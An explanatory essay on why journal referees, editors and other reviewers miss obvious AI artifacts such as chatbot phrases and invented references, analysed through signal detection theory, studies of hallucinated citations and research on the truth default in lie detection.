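# Why human reviewers miss obvious AI artifacts, and how oversight can allow for it

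## What reviewers are asked to notice, and how noticing is measured

In 2024 a journal published a paper on treating COVID-19 with PCSK9 inhibitors, a class of cholesterol-lowering drugs. One sentence in the paper began "As of my last knowledge update in September 2023", a phrase chatbots use to indicate where their training data end. When Glynn (2024) described the case in *Suspected Undeclared Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Academic Literature*, the journal had issued an erratum but left the sentence in place.

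The phrase is an artifact, a mark that generation leaves in an AI output. Other artifacts include impossible figures, such as a diagram of an animal with the wrong organs, and hallucinated references, which are a language model's citations to works that do not exist. A reviewer is any person whose job includes checking an AI output before someone uses it. Reviewers include journal referees and editors, physicians who read a machine's suggested diagnosis, and programmers who approve a machine's code. Writers on AI governance usually call the same person an overseer. Some reviewers know they are checking a machine's work. The referees of the COVID-19 paper probably did not, since Glynn collected cases in which authors appear not to have declared their use of AI.

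Reviewers often miss faults that look obvious once somebody points them out. "Checking AI output" covers at least three different jobs, so it helps to establish what reviewers were supposed to catch before asking why they missed it.

### Recognising a machine, finding an error, doing something about it

One task for reviewers is to recognize when a machine produced the text. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) measured this ability separately. Participants who had worked online with AI and human teammates labelled each teammate as AI, human or "not sure", and the analysis scored how well they told the two apart, regardless of whether what the teammates had said was true.

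Recognizing that an output is wrong is a separate task, and it mostly requires knowledge of the subject. *KPMG pulled its AI report* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the consultancy KPMG withdrew a report on AI agents after UBS, Britain's National Health Service and others said that its claims about them were untrue. They could object because they knew their own affairs, whether or not they recognized machine-written prose. GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, later attributed the errors to AI. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) counts unfair outputs as errors too, and points out that measuring how well people detect unfairness requires first choosing a standard of fairness.

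Then somebody has to act. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide human oversight into monitoring a system and intervening in it, and overseers can fail at either. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) takes over from earlier work four conditions that an effective overseer must meet:

- causal power, meaning the ability to change the outcome
- epistemic access, meaning enough understanding of the system and its situation
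- self-control
- fitting intentions, meaning the will to do the job properly

A copy editor who spots a chatbot phrase the night before publication, but has no authority to stop the issue, has epistemic access without causal power. Readers of the printed journal cannot tell whether the editor the saw the phrase or missed it. This complicates all evidence drawn from published mistakes, including the COVID-19 paper. The sentence in that paper may have survived the erratum because nobody noticed it, or because somebody noticed and let it stand.

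### What an artifact proves

The COVID-19 sentence went on to say that clinical data supporting the treatment were limited, which may have been correct. The chatbot phrase before this claim is strong evidence of where the text came from, and fairly strong evidence that neither the authors nor the journal read it closely, but much weaker evidence that the claim is false.

Authors who submit unchecked output from a language model to arXiv, where researchers in physics, mathematics and computer science post papers before peer review, risk a year's suspension (CERN Courier, 2026). The proof can be a hallucinated reference or a comment from the model to its user. The explanation quoted by 404 Media is that such evidence "means we can't trust anything in the paper". This reasoning is sound, because readers rely on authors having checked their paper, and an artifact removes the reason for that reliance.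 But it doesn't show which claims are false, if any. In one notorious case, a lithium-battery paper opened with a chatbot's "Certainly, here is". According to Pesquisa FAPESP, the phrase prompted a closer look, which revealed images copied from another paper.

Unlike most artifacts, a hallucinated reference is also an error, because the cited work does not exist. But errors can also occur without any artifact. Aaron Tay, who heads data services at the library of Singapore Management University, tested 100 references from newer AI research tools and found that these tools almost never invent a work, because they retrieve real papers and verify each citation with ordinary code. The remaining errors are real papers cited for claims they do not support, and a reviewer who only checks whether each reference exists will miss all of them.

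### Hits, false alarms and the two numbers behind them

Suppose the job is clear and somebody knows which items are faulty. The hit rate is the share of faulty items that the reviewer flags, and the rest are misses. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound items that the reviewer flags. The base rate is the share of all items that are faulty.

A hit rate means little without the false-alarm rate, since anyone can score 100% by flagging everything. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, combines the two. It assumes that each item gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that something is wrong. This amount varies from item to item, forming overlapping bell curves of equal width for sound and faulty items, with a higher average for the faulty ones. The reviewer flags an item when the evidence exceeds a threshold.

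Two quantities then describe the reviewer. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two curves, in units of their spread, and expresses how well the reviewer tells faulty items from sound ones. The criterion, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves, and expresses how much evidence the reviewer needs before flagging. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

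d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The formulas follow from setting the midpoint at zero, so that faulty items average d′/2 and sound ones average −d′/2. With the threshold at c, z(hit rate) equals d′/2 − c and z(false-alarm rate) equals −d′/2 − c. Subtracting the second from the first gives d′, and adding them gives −2c. The value of c is positive for a reviewer who is reluctant to flag and negative for one who flags readily.

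### A thousand outputs

Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 outputs, of which 10 are faulty (a base rate of 1%). If her hit rate is 70% and her false-alarm rate is 5%, she catches 7 faults and misses 3. She also flags about 50 of the 990 sound outputs, so only about 12% of her flags mark real faults.

Fifty false flags waste a lot of effort, and her colleagues may well complain. Suppose she responds by flagging more reluctantly, until her false-alarm rate is 1%. If her d′ stays at about 2.17, the formula implies that her hit rate drops to about 44%.

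| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 1% |
| Hit rate | 70% | 44% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.17 | 2.17 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.56 | 1.24 |
| Faults caught, of 10 | 7 | about 4 |
| Sound outputs flagged, of 990 | about 50 | about 10 |
| Share of flags that are real | 12% | 31% |
| Share of all verdicts that are right | 95% | 98% |

She now misses more than half of the faults, though she has lost no ability. Her scores in the last two rows of the table have even improved. A colleague who flagged nothing and never opened the files would score even higher on the bottom row, with 99% of verdicts right.

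The two causes of a low hit rate need different remedies. A reviewer with low sensitivity needs better information, training or tools. A reviewer with a high criterion can already see many of the faults she approves, so the remedy is to change the consequences of speaking up or her estimate of how likely a fault is.

The share of flags that are real depends on the base rate of faults as well as on the reviewer. With 100 faulty outputs in the thousand instead of 10, the original rates of 70% and 5% would yield 70 real flags and 45 false ones, so 61% of flags would be real. The reviewer would look far more useful without doing better work. Real reviewers' rates also change as faults become rarer. Radiologists miss a larger share of abnormalities when abnormalities are rare, a pattern known as the prevalence effect, which *Visual Illusions in Radiology* describes.

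An experiment with AI models as reviewers shows how badly the hit rate can mislead on its own. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models judge restaurant recommendations, half of which contained a planted error, a known fault inserted to measure whether reviewers catch it. The models were always shown the evidence against each faulty recommendation, but the experiment varied the account of how the recommending assistant had supposedly checked its work. Across the five models, the hit rate was 99.3% with no account and 100% with the most detailed one. But in the most susceptible model, the false alarm rate rose from 58% to 96% as the accounts grew more elaborate, until it was rejecting nearly every recommendation, good or bad.

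Chen and colleagues interpret this as a shift of criterion towards rejection. The direction is clear, but with hit rates so close to 100%, it is hard to tell whether only the criterion moved. If the hit rate stayed at exactly 99%, that rise in false alarms would by itself cut d′ from about 2.1 to about 0.6. A hit rate of exactly 100% has an infinite z, so researchers apply a small correction, commonly adding half an item to the count of hits and one to the number of faulty items. Ten catches out of ten then become 10.5 out of 11, or 95%. The d′ of a near-perfect reviewer therefore depends partly on the correction used.

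Small samples also make moderate hit rates hard to measure. If a reviewer's true hit rate is 70% and each batch contains ten faults, she will by chance catch five or fewer in about one batch in seven, and nine or more in about one in seven. If only 1% of its outputs are faulty, an organisation would have to review thousands of them, and establish which were actually faulty, to measure precisely how good its reviewers are. Planted errors avoid both problems, as long as they resemble real ones. Asking reviewers how well they did does not solve these problems. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an experiment on supervising AI agents, found that participants were often highly confident just after missing a defect.

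### Hindsight and the missing denominator

Most people see these failures in screenshots with the offending phrase already circled, which makes the fault seem easier to spot than it was. This is hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable or obvious once it has happened. The effect is well established; *Complexity in simulation-based education* cites a review that identified over 800 published articles on it. It also arises in malpractice suits against radiologists. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin, who wrote on such suits, as saying that once somebody points out an abnormality on an X-ray, even lay jurors can see it, and it becomes hard to persuade them to excuse a trained radiologist for missing it.

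Editors can go through the same change of view within days. In December 2026, The Martello Journal (2026) apologised in *We Got Hosed* for publishing work that its editors had become "very confident" was machine-written. They had accepted it in the ordinary way, then reread it after an anonymous email accused the contributor of relying on AI in other publications. The contributor denies it. Whoever is right, the second reading was a different task from the first, because the editors now had one suspect, one kind of fault to look for and a strong reason to expect it. In signal detection terms, their estimate of the base rate had jumped, and a reader who expects more faults will sensibly flag on less evidence. How plain the signs looked on the second reading is therefore a poor guide to the hit rate anyone could have expected on the first.

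Artifacts look more obvious in hindsight, but that does not excuse every miss. Reviewers need no training to see that a medical paper should not mention its own last knowledge update. Still, to find out how often readers would catch such a sentence without warning, researchers need to show it to readers who haven't been warned.

Collections of known failures cannot show what share of AI artifacts reviewers catch, however long they grow. Retraction Watch's *Papers and peer reviews with evidence of ChatGPT writing* relies on a search strategy developed by Guillaume Cabanac, who posts the results on a site for public comments on papers. Glynn searched Google Scholar for similar phrases and analysed the first 500 examples. Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*, keeps a running tracker of newsroom mistakes. All three show that a kind of failure happens, but they include only the misses that somebody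 later found and leave out the manuscripts and drafts that editors quietly sent back. If Glynn's 500 examples were the only misses, the hit rate would be 50% if editors had caught another 500 and 99% if they had caught 49,500, but the list would be the same. Glynn thinks the 500 are probably a small fraction of the undeclared AI text in the literature, so even the count of misses is incomplete.

The missing denominator can also distort comparisons within a list. Glynn found that the journals in his collection had higher citation scores than other journals, and remarked that such journals ought to have the resources to avoid these oversights. But they also publish far more: among journals in the citation database he used, those in his collection published a median of 363 documents in 2023, against 42 for the rest. A journal that publishes nearly nine times as many papers has many more chances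 to let a bad sentence through, and his comparison counted each journal once, whatever its size. Prestigious journals may well be no more careful than others, but a fair test would need to count the faulty manuscripts each journal received, including those it rejected.

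## Chatbot phrases and invented references that editors and reviewers passed

Glynn calls his collection of suspected cases Academ-AI. A revised version of his analysis covers 768 examples instead of 500. Among the first 500:

- 13.8% address the reader as "you", for example to offer more specific help in return for more details
- 11.6% contain "Regenerate response", the label of a button in early versions of ChatGPT, which the authors seem to have copied along with the answer
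- 8.6% contain a statement that the writer is an AI language model
- 8.6% contain a warning that the writer has no access to some kind of data

One paper can fall under several of these. A case report on a four-month-old girl with injured liver vessels breaks off mid-sentence with "I'm very sorry, but I don't have access to real-time information", followed by a statement that the writer is an AI language model.

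Some of these phrases are easier to overlook than a sentence about the writer's last knowledge update. Glynn is not surprised that a stray "you" or "I" fails to make reviewers think of AI. "Regenerate response" is only two words long, and in one *PLOS ONE* paper on blended learning it appeared in the reference list. After someone noticed it, a check of the whole list showed that 18 of the 76 references apparently did not exist. Referees, copy editors and typesetters had all missed them. If the authors had left the phrase out when they copied the chatbot's answer, the invented references might never have been found.

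About one in five of the 500 examples were published by a major publisher with an explicit policy against undeclared AI text. The journals in the collection are more likely than others to charge authors a publication fee, and their fees are higher. This may only reflect how many papers they publish, as may their citation scores.

Journals had corrected or retracted only 15 of the 500 papers (3%). They retracted six, published formal corrections for five, and changed five without notice, one of which later received a formal correction and is counted in both groups. The formal notices took a median of 104 days to appear. Only one of the five corrections brought the paper into line with the publisher's policy on declaring AI use. The erratum for the COVID-19 paper attributed the text to the writing tools Grammarly and Quillbot. In the 768-example version, Glynn still describes corrections as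 extremely rare and often inadequate. The 3% partly reflects how few people report these phrases, since a journal can only correct what somebody has brought to its attention.

Such phrases were also rare in published journals as a whole, at least in early 2024. In March 2024 The Scholarly Kitchen (2024), a blog on academic publishing, reported searches for three typical phrases in Dimensions, a database of research publications. The phrases appeared in about four of nearly 5.7 million articles (0.00007%). Retraction Watch's longer list had 77 items at the time, 45 of them journal articles, or about eight per million. (The blog printed a lower rate, which matches the 32 items it had excluded rather than the 45 journal articles.) These rates don't show how well reviewers spot such phrases, because most authors may delete them before submitting.

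### The rat figure, and misses outside science

In February 2024 *Frontiers in Cell and Developmental Biology* published an article on sperm stem cells with AI-generated figures, including a cross-section of a rat with anatomically impossible genitals. The publisher, Frontiers, retracted the article three days later. The figure became a standard example of reviewers missing an obvious error.

Monitoring worked at least partly, since at least one reviewer saw the problem, but intervention failed. According to Frontiers, a reviewer raised valid concerns about the figures and asked for changes, the authors never responded, and the journal published the article anyway. A reviewer of the article told Motherboard, the technology section of Vice, that he had judged only the science and considered the AI figures a matter for the publisher.

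Newspapers have printed both kinds of artifact. In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* ran a summer reading list on which ten of the fifteen books did not exist. It came in an outside supplier's supplement that the newsroom had not reviewed. That November the Pakistani newspaper *Dawn* printed a business story with a chatbot's offer of a "snappier" version still in it. Ace Linguist (2025), a language blog, discusses novels whose authors appear to have left AI prompts in the text. The blogger doubts that anyone would have noticed the AI use without the prompts, because "romantasy", a mix of romance and fantasy, already has such a predictable style. Glynn's revised collection includes textbooks from large, highly respected publishers.

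### Counting invented references

An author can remove a chatbot phrase with a minute's proofreading. An invented reference is harder to remove because it looks like any other until somebody searches for the work. That difficulty, and the fact that a cited work either exists or doesn't, make invented references more useful for measuring what reviewers let through.

GPTZero, an AI-detection company, checked more than 4,000 papers from the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference. Fortune (2026) reported that at least 53 accepted papers, about 1.3% of those checked, contained invented citations, although at least three reviewers had assessed each one. Many of these papers' authors and reviewers presumably know that language models make things up.

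The largest count comes from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, who checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They extracted each reference's title and looked for a similar one in an index built from two large bibliographic databases, which matched 95.1% of references. They then used a language model to discard references to non-academic sources and repair badly extracted titles, which left 1.54% unmatched. Finally, they looked up the rest on Google Scholar.

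Some real references still fail a search like this, because an old report is in no database or a title is garbled. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured the share of unmatched references before language models came into wide use and counted only the later excess as hallucinated, without trying to decide which individual references were fake. For instance, if 1% of references had no match in 2021 and 1.4% had none in 2025, the estimate for 2025 would be 0.4%. In the real data, the unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022, began to climb in 2023 and rose fastest from mid-2024.

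| Collection | What it holds | Estimated share of references hallucinated, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Preprints, mainly in physics, mathematics and computing | 0.39% |
| bioRxiv | Preprints in biology | 0.21% |
| SSRN | Working papers in social science, law and the humanities | 1.91% |
| PubMed Central | Peer-reviewed journal papers, mostly biomedical | 0.27% |

Zhao and colleagues estimate that these four collections gained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025, assuming that the trends up to August continued until December. Their method also assumes that ordinary errors stayed at their old level. If databases had become slower to index new work, for example, the estimate would be too high. But papers whose wording suggests heavier use of AI also have more unmatched references, which slow indexing would not easily explain. The method can also undercount, because it accepted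 a reference as valid if Google Scholar showed several papers citing the same title, so an invented work that other authors have copied can pass as real.

Most of the affected papers contain only a few such references among many good ones. The share of papers in which at least half of the references had no match rose by only 0.02 percentage points in PubMed Central and about 2 points in SSRN. A reviewer who checks three or four references from a long list will therefore usually find nothing wrong. If two of 50 references are invented, a random sample of four will miss both about 85% of the time.

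A separate audit of biomedical papers, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, found an invented reference in one paper in 277 in early 2026, a tenfold rise from one in 2,828 in 2023. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest a much higher level. Even in their least affected collection, the share of papers with at least one unmatched reference rose by about 2 percentage points, or one extra paper in 50. The audits probably used different standards for calling a reference invented. Both show a steep rise, but the true share of affected papers is still uncertain by a factor of about five.

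### How much the existing checks stop

Collections like Academ-AI contain only cases that got through review. Zhao and colleagues also examined 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. By August 2025, about 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts were hallucinated, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. Even so, the researchers estimate that 78.8% of non-existent citations pass moderation.

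arXiv's moderators, who also use automated screening, may have rejected the other 21.2% of these manuscripts for reasons unrelated to the invented references, so the figure does not measure how often they detect them. arXiv did not design its moderation to audit reference lists. Weak papers tend to have several faults at once, so a moderator who never looked at the references would still stop some invented ones by rejecting bad papers.

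Zhao and colleagues took 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that contained unmatched references, checked the published versions in PubMed Central, and estimate that 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there. Referees may not be responsible for removing all of the other 14.7%, since authors also cut and rewrite reference lists on their own. But the sample leaves out preprints that were never published, some of which may have been rejected because a referee noticed the references, so journals as a whole may stop more than 14.7%.

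The first rate comes from arXiv's moderation of physics, mathematics and computing papers, and the second from biology preprints that other people had screened. Multiplying them gives about two thirds, but that is not the share of invented references that got past both checks in any real group of papers.

The PubMed Central data also help with the question of prestige that Academ-AI left open. They give the share of each journal's references that are hallucinated, so a journal doesn't look worse just because it publishes more. Rates were markedly lower in the most cited tenth of journals and markedly higher in the least cited tenth. Among the rest, they ranged from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear trend, so a fairly prestigious journal is not much safer than a middling one. It is impossible to tell from published papers whether the top journals check better or receive cleaner manuscripts.

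### Why referees pass them

Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, surveyed 94 researchers, 30 of whom answered questions about their work as reviewers. Of these 30, 23 (76.7%) said they did not check references thoroughly, and 24 (80%) had never suspected a fake reference in a submission. Even if the sample were random, 30 reviewers are so few that the first share could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 90% among reviewers generally. The sample was not random, because Xu and colleagues recruited through social media and by emailing authors and committee members of AI and computer-security conferences. People also like to look diligent in surveys, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, so careful checking may be even rarer than the reviewers reported.

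The same survey suggests that ignorance of the problem is not the main cause. Of the respondents who use AI in their research, 41.3% said they encounter hallucinated citations often or very often. Researchers apparently know from using chatbots that they invent references, but don't expect to find invented references in a colleague's manuscript. This fits the truth default, people's tendency to assume honesty until something makes them suspicious.

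Little in an invented reference arouses suspicion. One that Xu and colleagues found in a NeurIPS 2025 paper credits "Alex Brown and James Wilson" with an article on watermarking source code in the *Journal of Software Engineering*. Many real researchers have names as ordinary as these. Zhao and colleagues found that authors named in hallucinated references are less likely than usual to be real people, but those who are real tend to be prominent, with 68.8% more publications than authors cited in comparable genuine references. A referee may well be reassured by seeing a familiar name.

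In signal detection terms, a referee who only reads the reference list has a sensitivity close to zero. Lowering her criterion would raise the share of real references she flags about as much as the share of invented ones. Searching for the references helps because it gives her new evidence, but even that can mislead. Google Scholar creates entries for works found only in other papers' reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues found that a growing share of references lead only to such entries. Xu and colleagues traced one example, a 2018 article on hardware security that several papers cite. A hurried reviewer who saw its entry would accept the reference, but the volume and page numbers do not match the journal's records, and the article is not in the journal's archive.

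Checking references takes work. Xu and colleagues also checked 2.2 million references from 56,381 papers at eight leading AI and computer-security conferences between 2020 and 2025. Their software flagged 2,530, and 16 trained assistants spent about a month checking each of these by hand at least twice. Only 739 were invalid. The rest were real papers that the software had failed to match, or websites and other non-academic sources.

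In 2025, 1.61% of the papers, or about one in 62, contained at least one invalid reference. With an average of 39 references per paper, a referee would have to look up about 2,400 references to find one affected paper, which would take 40 hours at a minute each. Skipping this check is a fairly reasonable decision, since referees also have to judge methods and results in the few hours they spend on a review, and nobody thanks them for confirming that references are valid.

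Editors and reviewers were also passing invalid references before chatbots. The share of papers with an invalid reference averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024, and it was already at about this level before ChatGPT appeared. One 2022 paper cites a work that does not appear in the 2021 conference proceedings it names. Another 16 papers give the same wrong title for a real and well-known paper, probably because they copied it from the "cite" button on OpenReview, a site that many AI conferences use for peer review. An unmatched reference alone is therefore weak evidence of AI use. The 80.9% rise in 2025 is better evidence.

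### The ACL 2026 check

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) runs one of the main conferences on language technology. Before the 2026 conference, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe had shown in *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) that about 300 papers at earlier ACL conferences contained hallucinated references. The organisers required authors to verify every citation for the 2026 conference. Reviewers still identified many non-existent references, and ACL rejected the submissions that contained them.

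More than 100 accepted papers cited at least one nonexistent work. The organisers ran an automated check for suspicious citations while preparing the final versions for publication. Program chairs and senior area chairs, the researchers who oversee the reviewing, then examined every flag to confirm which works did not exist.

The organisers explained that they could use an automated system at that point because the papers were about to be published and no longer had to remain anonymous. The reviewers had therefore worked without it. Journals and conferences could presumably arrange a check at submission that respects confidentiality, and 70.2% of the researchers Xu and colleagues surveyed strongly support automatic checking at that stage.

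People also had to check the flags. Seven in ten of the flags in Xu and colleagues' study were false, so a conference that rejected papers on flags alone would punish many innocent authors. Chatbots could not safely have done this checking in 2025. When Xu and colleagues gave 13 models from that time 100 references to judge, half of them invalid, the models were right 38% of the time on average. The best one caught all 50 invalid references but also rejected 44 of the 50 valid ones. An average this far below the 50% expected from guessing suggests that something in the set-up worked against the models, and the researchers warn that the search function may not have worked as it does in the vendors' own products.

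The program chairs decided to reject the 100-odd papers, though some authors might already have made travel plans. ACL's executive then ruled that the papers must go through the normal resubmission process. An author who still wants to publish with ACL has to correct the reference list and resubmit the paper, which will be judged like any other submission.

### Whose job it was

Reviewers could fairly object that catching most of this was never their job. Journals ask referees whether the methods are sound and the findings new, but few ask them to confirm that the references exist. In Xu and colleagues' survey, 91.5% of respondents held authors primarily responsible for the accuracy of citations, and only 3.2% named reviewers. The 78.8% and the 85.3% are failure rates of a system in which nobody is assigned to check, so it would be unfair to conclude from them that moderators and referees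 are careless.

But the people responsible for checking references often neglect to do so. In the same survey, 41.5% admitted to pasting reference entries into their papers without checking them. Co-authors seem to provide some protection, since Zhao and colleagues found much lower rates of hallucinated references in papers by larger teams. Editorial experience does not guarantee that an author's references are real. Retraction Watch reports that Taylor & Francis retracted an opinion piece on academic freedom from the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* because some of its references did not exist. The journal's two editors and its deputy editor had written the piece and could not explain how the references got there.

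ACL's reviewers also deserve credit for finding many invented references without the software, as does the referee who objected to the rat. ACL has not said how many submissions it rejected during review, so nobody can work out the reviewers' hit rate, which could be respectable. People who notice a bad reference also don't always report it. In the *GHOSTCITE* survey, 44.4% of respondents said they would look into a suspicious reference privately or ignore it.

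Conference organisers disagree about how much an invented reference matters. The NeurIPS organisers responded to GPTZero's findings by pointing out that an incorrect reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. ACL's program chairs were much stricter, holding that a fabricated citation compromises the integrity of the whole document. NeurIPS is right about the typical case. Nearly nine in ten of the affected papers in Xu and colleagues' collection had a single invalid reference, often in a list of 40 or so. If that reference supports a passing remark about earlier work, it does not affect the quality of the experiments. An invented reference matters more when it supplies a dosage or a premise of the main argument.

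ACL's rule is easier to defend as a deterrent than as a judgment on each paper. A reviewer can leave that question open and look up the rest of the reference list, which is the easiest way to find out how much the authors left unchecked.

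## Why people do not suspect: experiments on detecting lies

Most reviewers in the *GHOSTCITE* survey had never suspected a fake reference, and experiments on lying suggest that people are ordinarily similarly unsuspicious of what others tell them. Nearly all of these experiments test how well people judge honesty when a researcher asks them to. Few test how often people think about honesty when nobody asks, which is closer to a reviewer's situation.

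### Judging honesty on request

In the standard experiment, some volunteers make short statements, true or false, and others judge whether each statement is a lie. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 documents covering 24,483 judges. In a typical study, 41 people judged 16 messages, each from a different speaker and about 52 seconds long, usually on video. The judges did not know the speakers and had no training or equipment.

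On average, people in these experiments were right 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. The best group averaged 73%, and fewer than one group in seven averaged above 60%.

Judges correctly classified 61.34% of truths but only 47.55% of lies. This gap is called the veracity effect, and Timothy Levine credits the idea to Hee Sun Park in *Deception and Deception Detection*. The effect stems from truth bias, the tendency to believe messages whether or not they are honest. Judges called about 57% of the messages true, although usually only half were.

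If a lie counts as a faulty item, the hit rate is 47.55% and the false-alarm rate is 38.66%. That gives a d′ of roughly 0.23, about a tenth of the 2.17 for a reviewer who catches 70% of faults with a 5% false-alarm rate. The criterion c is about 0.17, which means the judges were mildly reluctant to call anything a lie. In studies where judges caught more lies, they also tended to doubt more truths. Bond and DePaulo conclude that the studies differ mainly in how suspicious the judges were, and much less in how well they told lies from truths.

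Sensitivity is low partly because of how liars behave. Levine thinks a few people lie badly enough to give themselves away, which lifts average accuracy slightly above 50%, while most people look no less honest when they lie. He points out that most lies in everyday life come to light afterwards, through a confession or other evidence, but judges in the standard experiment have only the speaker's words and manner.

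### When lies are rare

Of the 384 groups of judges in the synthesis, 343 judged equal numbers of truths and lies. Few real settings have that mix. Park and Levine proposed a simple formula for what happens to accuracy in others:

accuracy = (share of truths × truth accuracy) + (share of lies × lie accuracy)

With Bond and DePaulo's averages, 1,000 messages would turn out as follows:

| Share of messages that are lies | Accuracy | Lies believed | Truths doubted | Accuracy of believing everything |
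|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54% | 262 of 500 | 193 of 500 | 50% |
| 10% | 60% | 52 of 100 | 348 of 900 | 90% |
| 1% | 61% | about 5 of 10 | 383 of 990 | 99% |

Overall accuracy rises from 54% to 61% as lies become rarer, but the judges have not improved and still miss slightly more than half of the lies. The formula assumes that their accuracy on truths and their accuracy on lies stay fixed as the share of lies changes. Levine reports that accuracy follows the predicted straight line in experiments that varied that share.

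The well-known 54% accuracy figure therefore applies to an even mix of truths and lies and is not a general measure of human ability. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses Bond and DePaulo's data from the perspective of Levine's theory, and the implications of this 50–50 design are one of its main subjects.

### The truth default

That theory, truth-default theory, grew out of an experiment Levine ran as a graduate student. He and Steve McCornack made some judges suspicious and found that even these judges were inclined to believe what they heard. In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, Levine recalls that he first attributed this inclination to lazy or flawed thinking and only later came to see it as useful.

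The central claim is that people passively take what others tell them as honest, and that the possibility of deception usually doesn't occur to them. This is the truth default, and it differs from truth bias. Someone who considers whether a statement is true and too readily decides that it is has a truth bias, but she is no longer in the truth default, because she has considered that the statement might be false.

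Something has to trigger that question. Clare (2014), in *Outcome Relevant Involvement as a Motivation for Spontaneous Veracity Judgment*, lists the triggers that Levine proposed:

- an apparent motive to deceive
- a manner that seems dishonest
- a message that does not hang together
- a conflict with facts the listener knows
- a warning from somebody else

Listeners start looking for evidence only when a trigger is strong enough to cross a threshold. In *How Information on a Motive to Lie Influences CBCA-Based Ratings*, for example, most participants who judged three statements about sexual harassment with no further information believed all three. Information suggesting a motive to lie made participants more doubtful, except when the statement was of high quality.

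Levine thinks the default is useful for two reasons. First, most communication is honest, so believing it usually leads to the right conclusion. The table supports this. When one message in 100 is a lie, a person who believes everything is right 99% of the time, while a person who judges each message by the speaker's manner is right 61% of the time. Second, checking everything would be impossible. In *When to believe lies*, Levine asks readers to imagine a world in which nobody could trust any message, and he expects that everyone in it would be paralyzed by uncertainty.

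This defence works less well for reviewers, whose job is to find the one bad item. Levine limits it to situations where most people are honest and being fooled does little harm, and he recommends suspicion where deception is common or especially damaging. A journal referee or a physician may face errors that are both rare and damaging, and the theory has no simple rule for such cases.

### What people think about when nobody asks

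The standard experiment asks people whether a statement was a lie. The question itself triggers them to consider deception, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have done so unprompted. David Clare and Levine studied this problem in *Documenting the Truth-Default* (2019), and Clare's dissertation describes experiments from the same line of work.

In the first experiment, 72 people watched recorded interviews in which speakers talked about themselves, and wrote down their thoughts. Some did this before answering the usual question about whether the speaker was honest, and others did it afterwards. Research assistants then counted how often the thoughts mentioned the speaker's honesty. Participants who wrote their thoughts first mentioned it for 4.23% of messages, compared with 23.93% for those who had just answered the question.

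In the second experiment, 68 people interviewed someone face to face and reported their thoughts aloud. They mentioned honesty for less than 1% of messages without a prompt and for 8.46% after one. The unprompted figure was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

These percentages count what people reported, and people can have doubts they don't write down. Clare's third experiment shows how much the method matters. He had 186 students watch a ten-minute job interview and gave them both the thought-listing task and a questionnaire on whether they had considered the applicant's honesty. Students who had received no instruction about honesty scored 5.26 out of 7 on the questionnaire, so they tended to agree that they had considered it. But on average, only about half a thought out of the roughly seven each student listed was about honesty. Either the lists leave out many such thoughts,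 or people who are asked whether they considered something tend to say yes.

The third experiment also tested two ways of making people question honesty. Clare told some students that the applicant might be deceptive and asked them to judge whether she was lying. This raised the number of thoughts about honesty from 0.57 to 1.17 per person, so even students with explicit instructions wrote mostly about other things. Separately, he varied the stakes by telling some students that the applicant wanted a seat on an advisory board whose decisions could affect them, and others that she wanted a research assistant's job. Students in the first group saw the interview as more relevant to their own lives, but they mentioned honesty about as often as the others (0.81 thoughts against 0.72). A sample of this size could miss a small effect, and the questionnaire scores leaned slightly towards one. Still,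 higher stakes alone don't seem to make people much more suspicious.

Extreme implausibility raises more suspicion. Levine, Punyanunt-Carter and Moore showed each participant one of six video clips, including lectures, political speeches, a news investigation and an over-the-top parody of one, then searched the thoughts participants listed for words related to deception. They found little sign of doubt except about the parody, and some viewers believed even the parody.

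Levine (2021) notes in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy* that psychologists often hire assistants to pose as fellow participants. Real participants almost never suspect the assistants and detect this lie close to 0% of the time, far below the 54% accuracy of people told to look for lies.

### What a warning changes

Levine reports that prompting people to suspect lies, by warning them, does not improve their overall accuracy. Warned judges catch more lies but also wrongly doubt more truths, and the two effects cancel out. In signal detection terms, the warning lowers the criterion for calling a statement a lie but leaves sensitivity unchanged.

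When lies are rare, catching more of them no longer offsets the extra false accusations. Suppose a warning raises the share of lies that judges catch by ten percentage points, from 47.55% to 57.55%. If their ability to tell lies from truths (d′) stays at 0.23, the share of truths they doubt also rises by about ten points, from 38.66% to 48.5%. Among 1,000 messages containing ten lies, the judges would catch one more lie and make nearly 100 more false accusations.

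Warnings about AI can have the same effect. *Echoes of Doubt* tested explainer videos on how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney can produce political disinformation or art, in an experiment with 897 Canadian adults. The videos made people more likely to call online news false, but no better at telling false news from genuine news. Recruiting naturally distrustful reviewers might not help either, since *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments* found no link between how generally trusting people are and how they judge the truth of statements.

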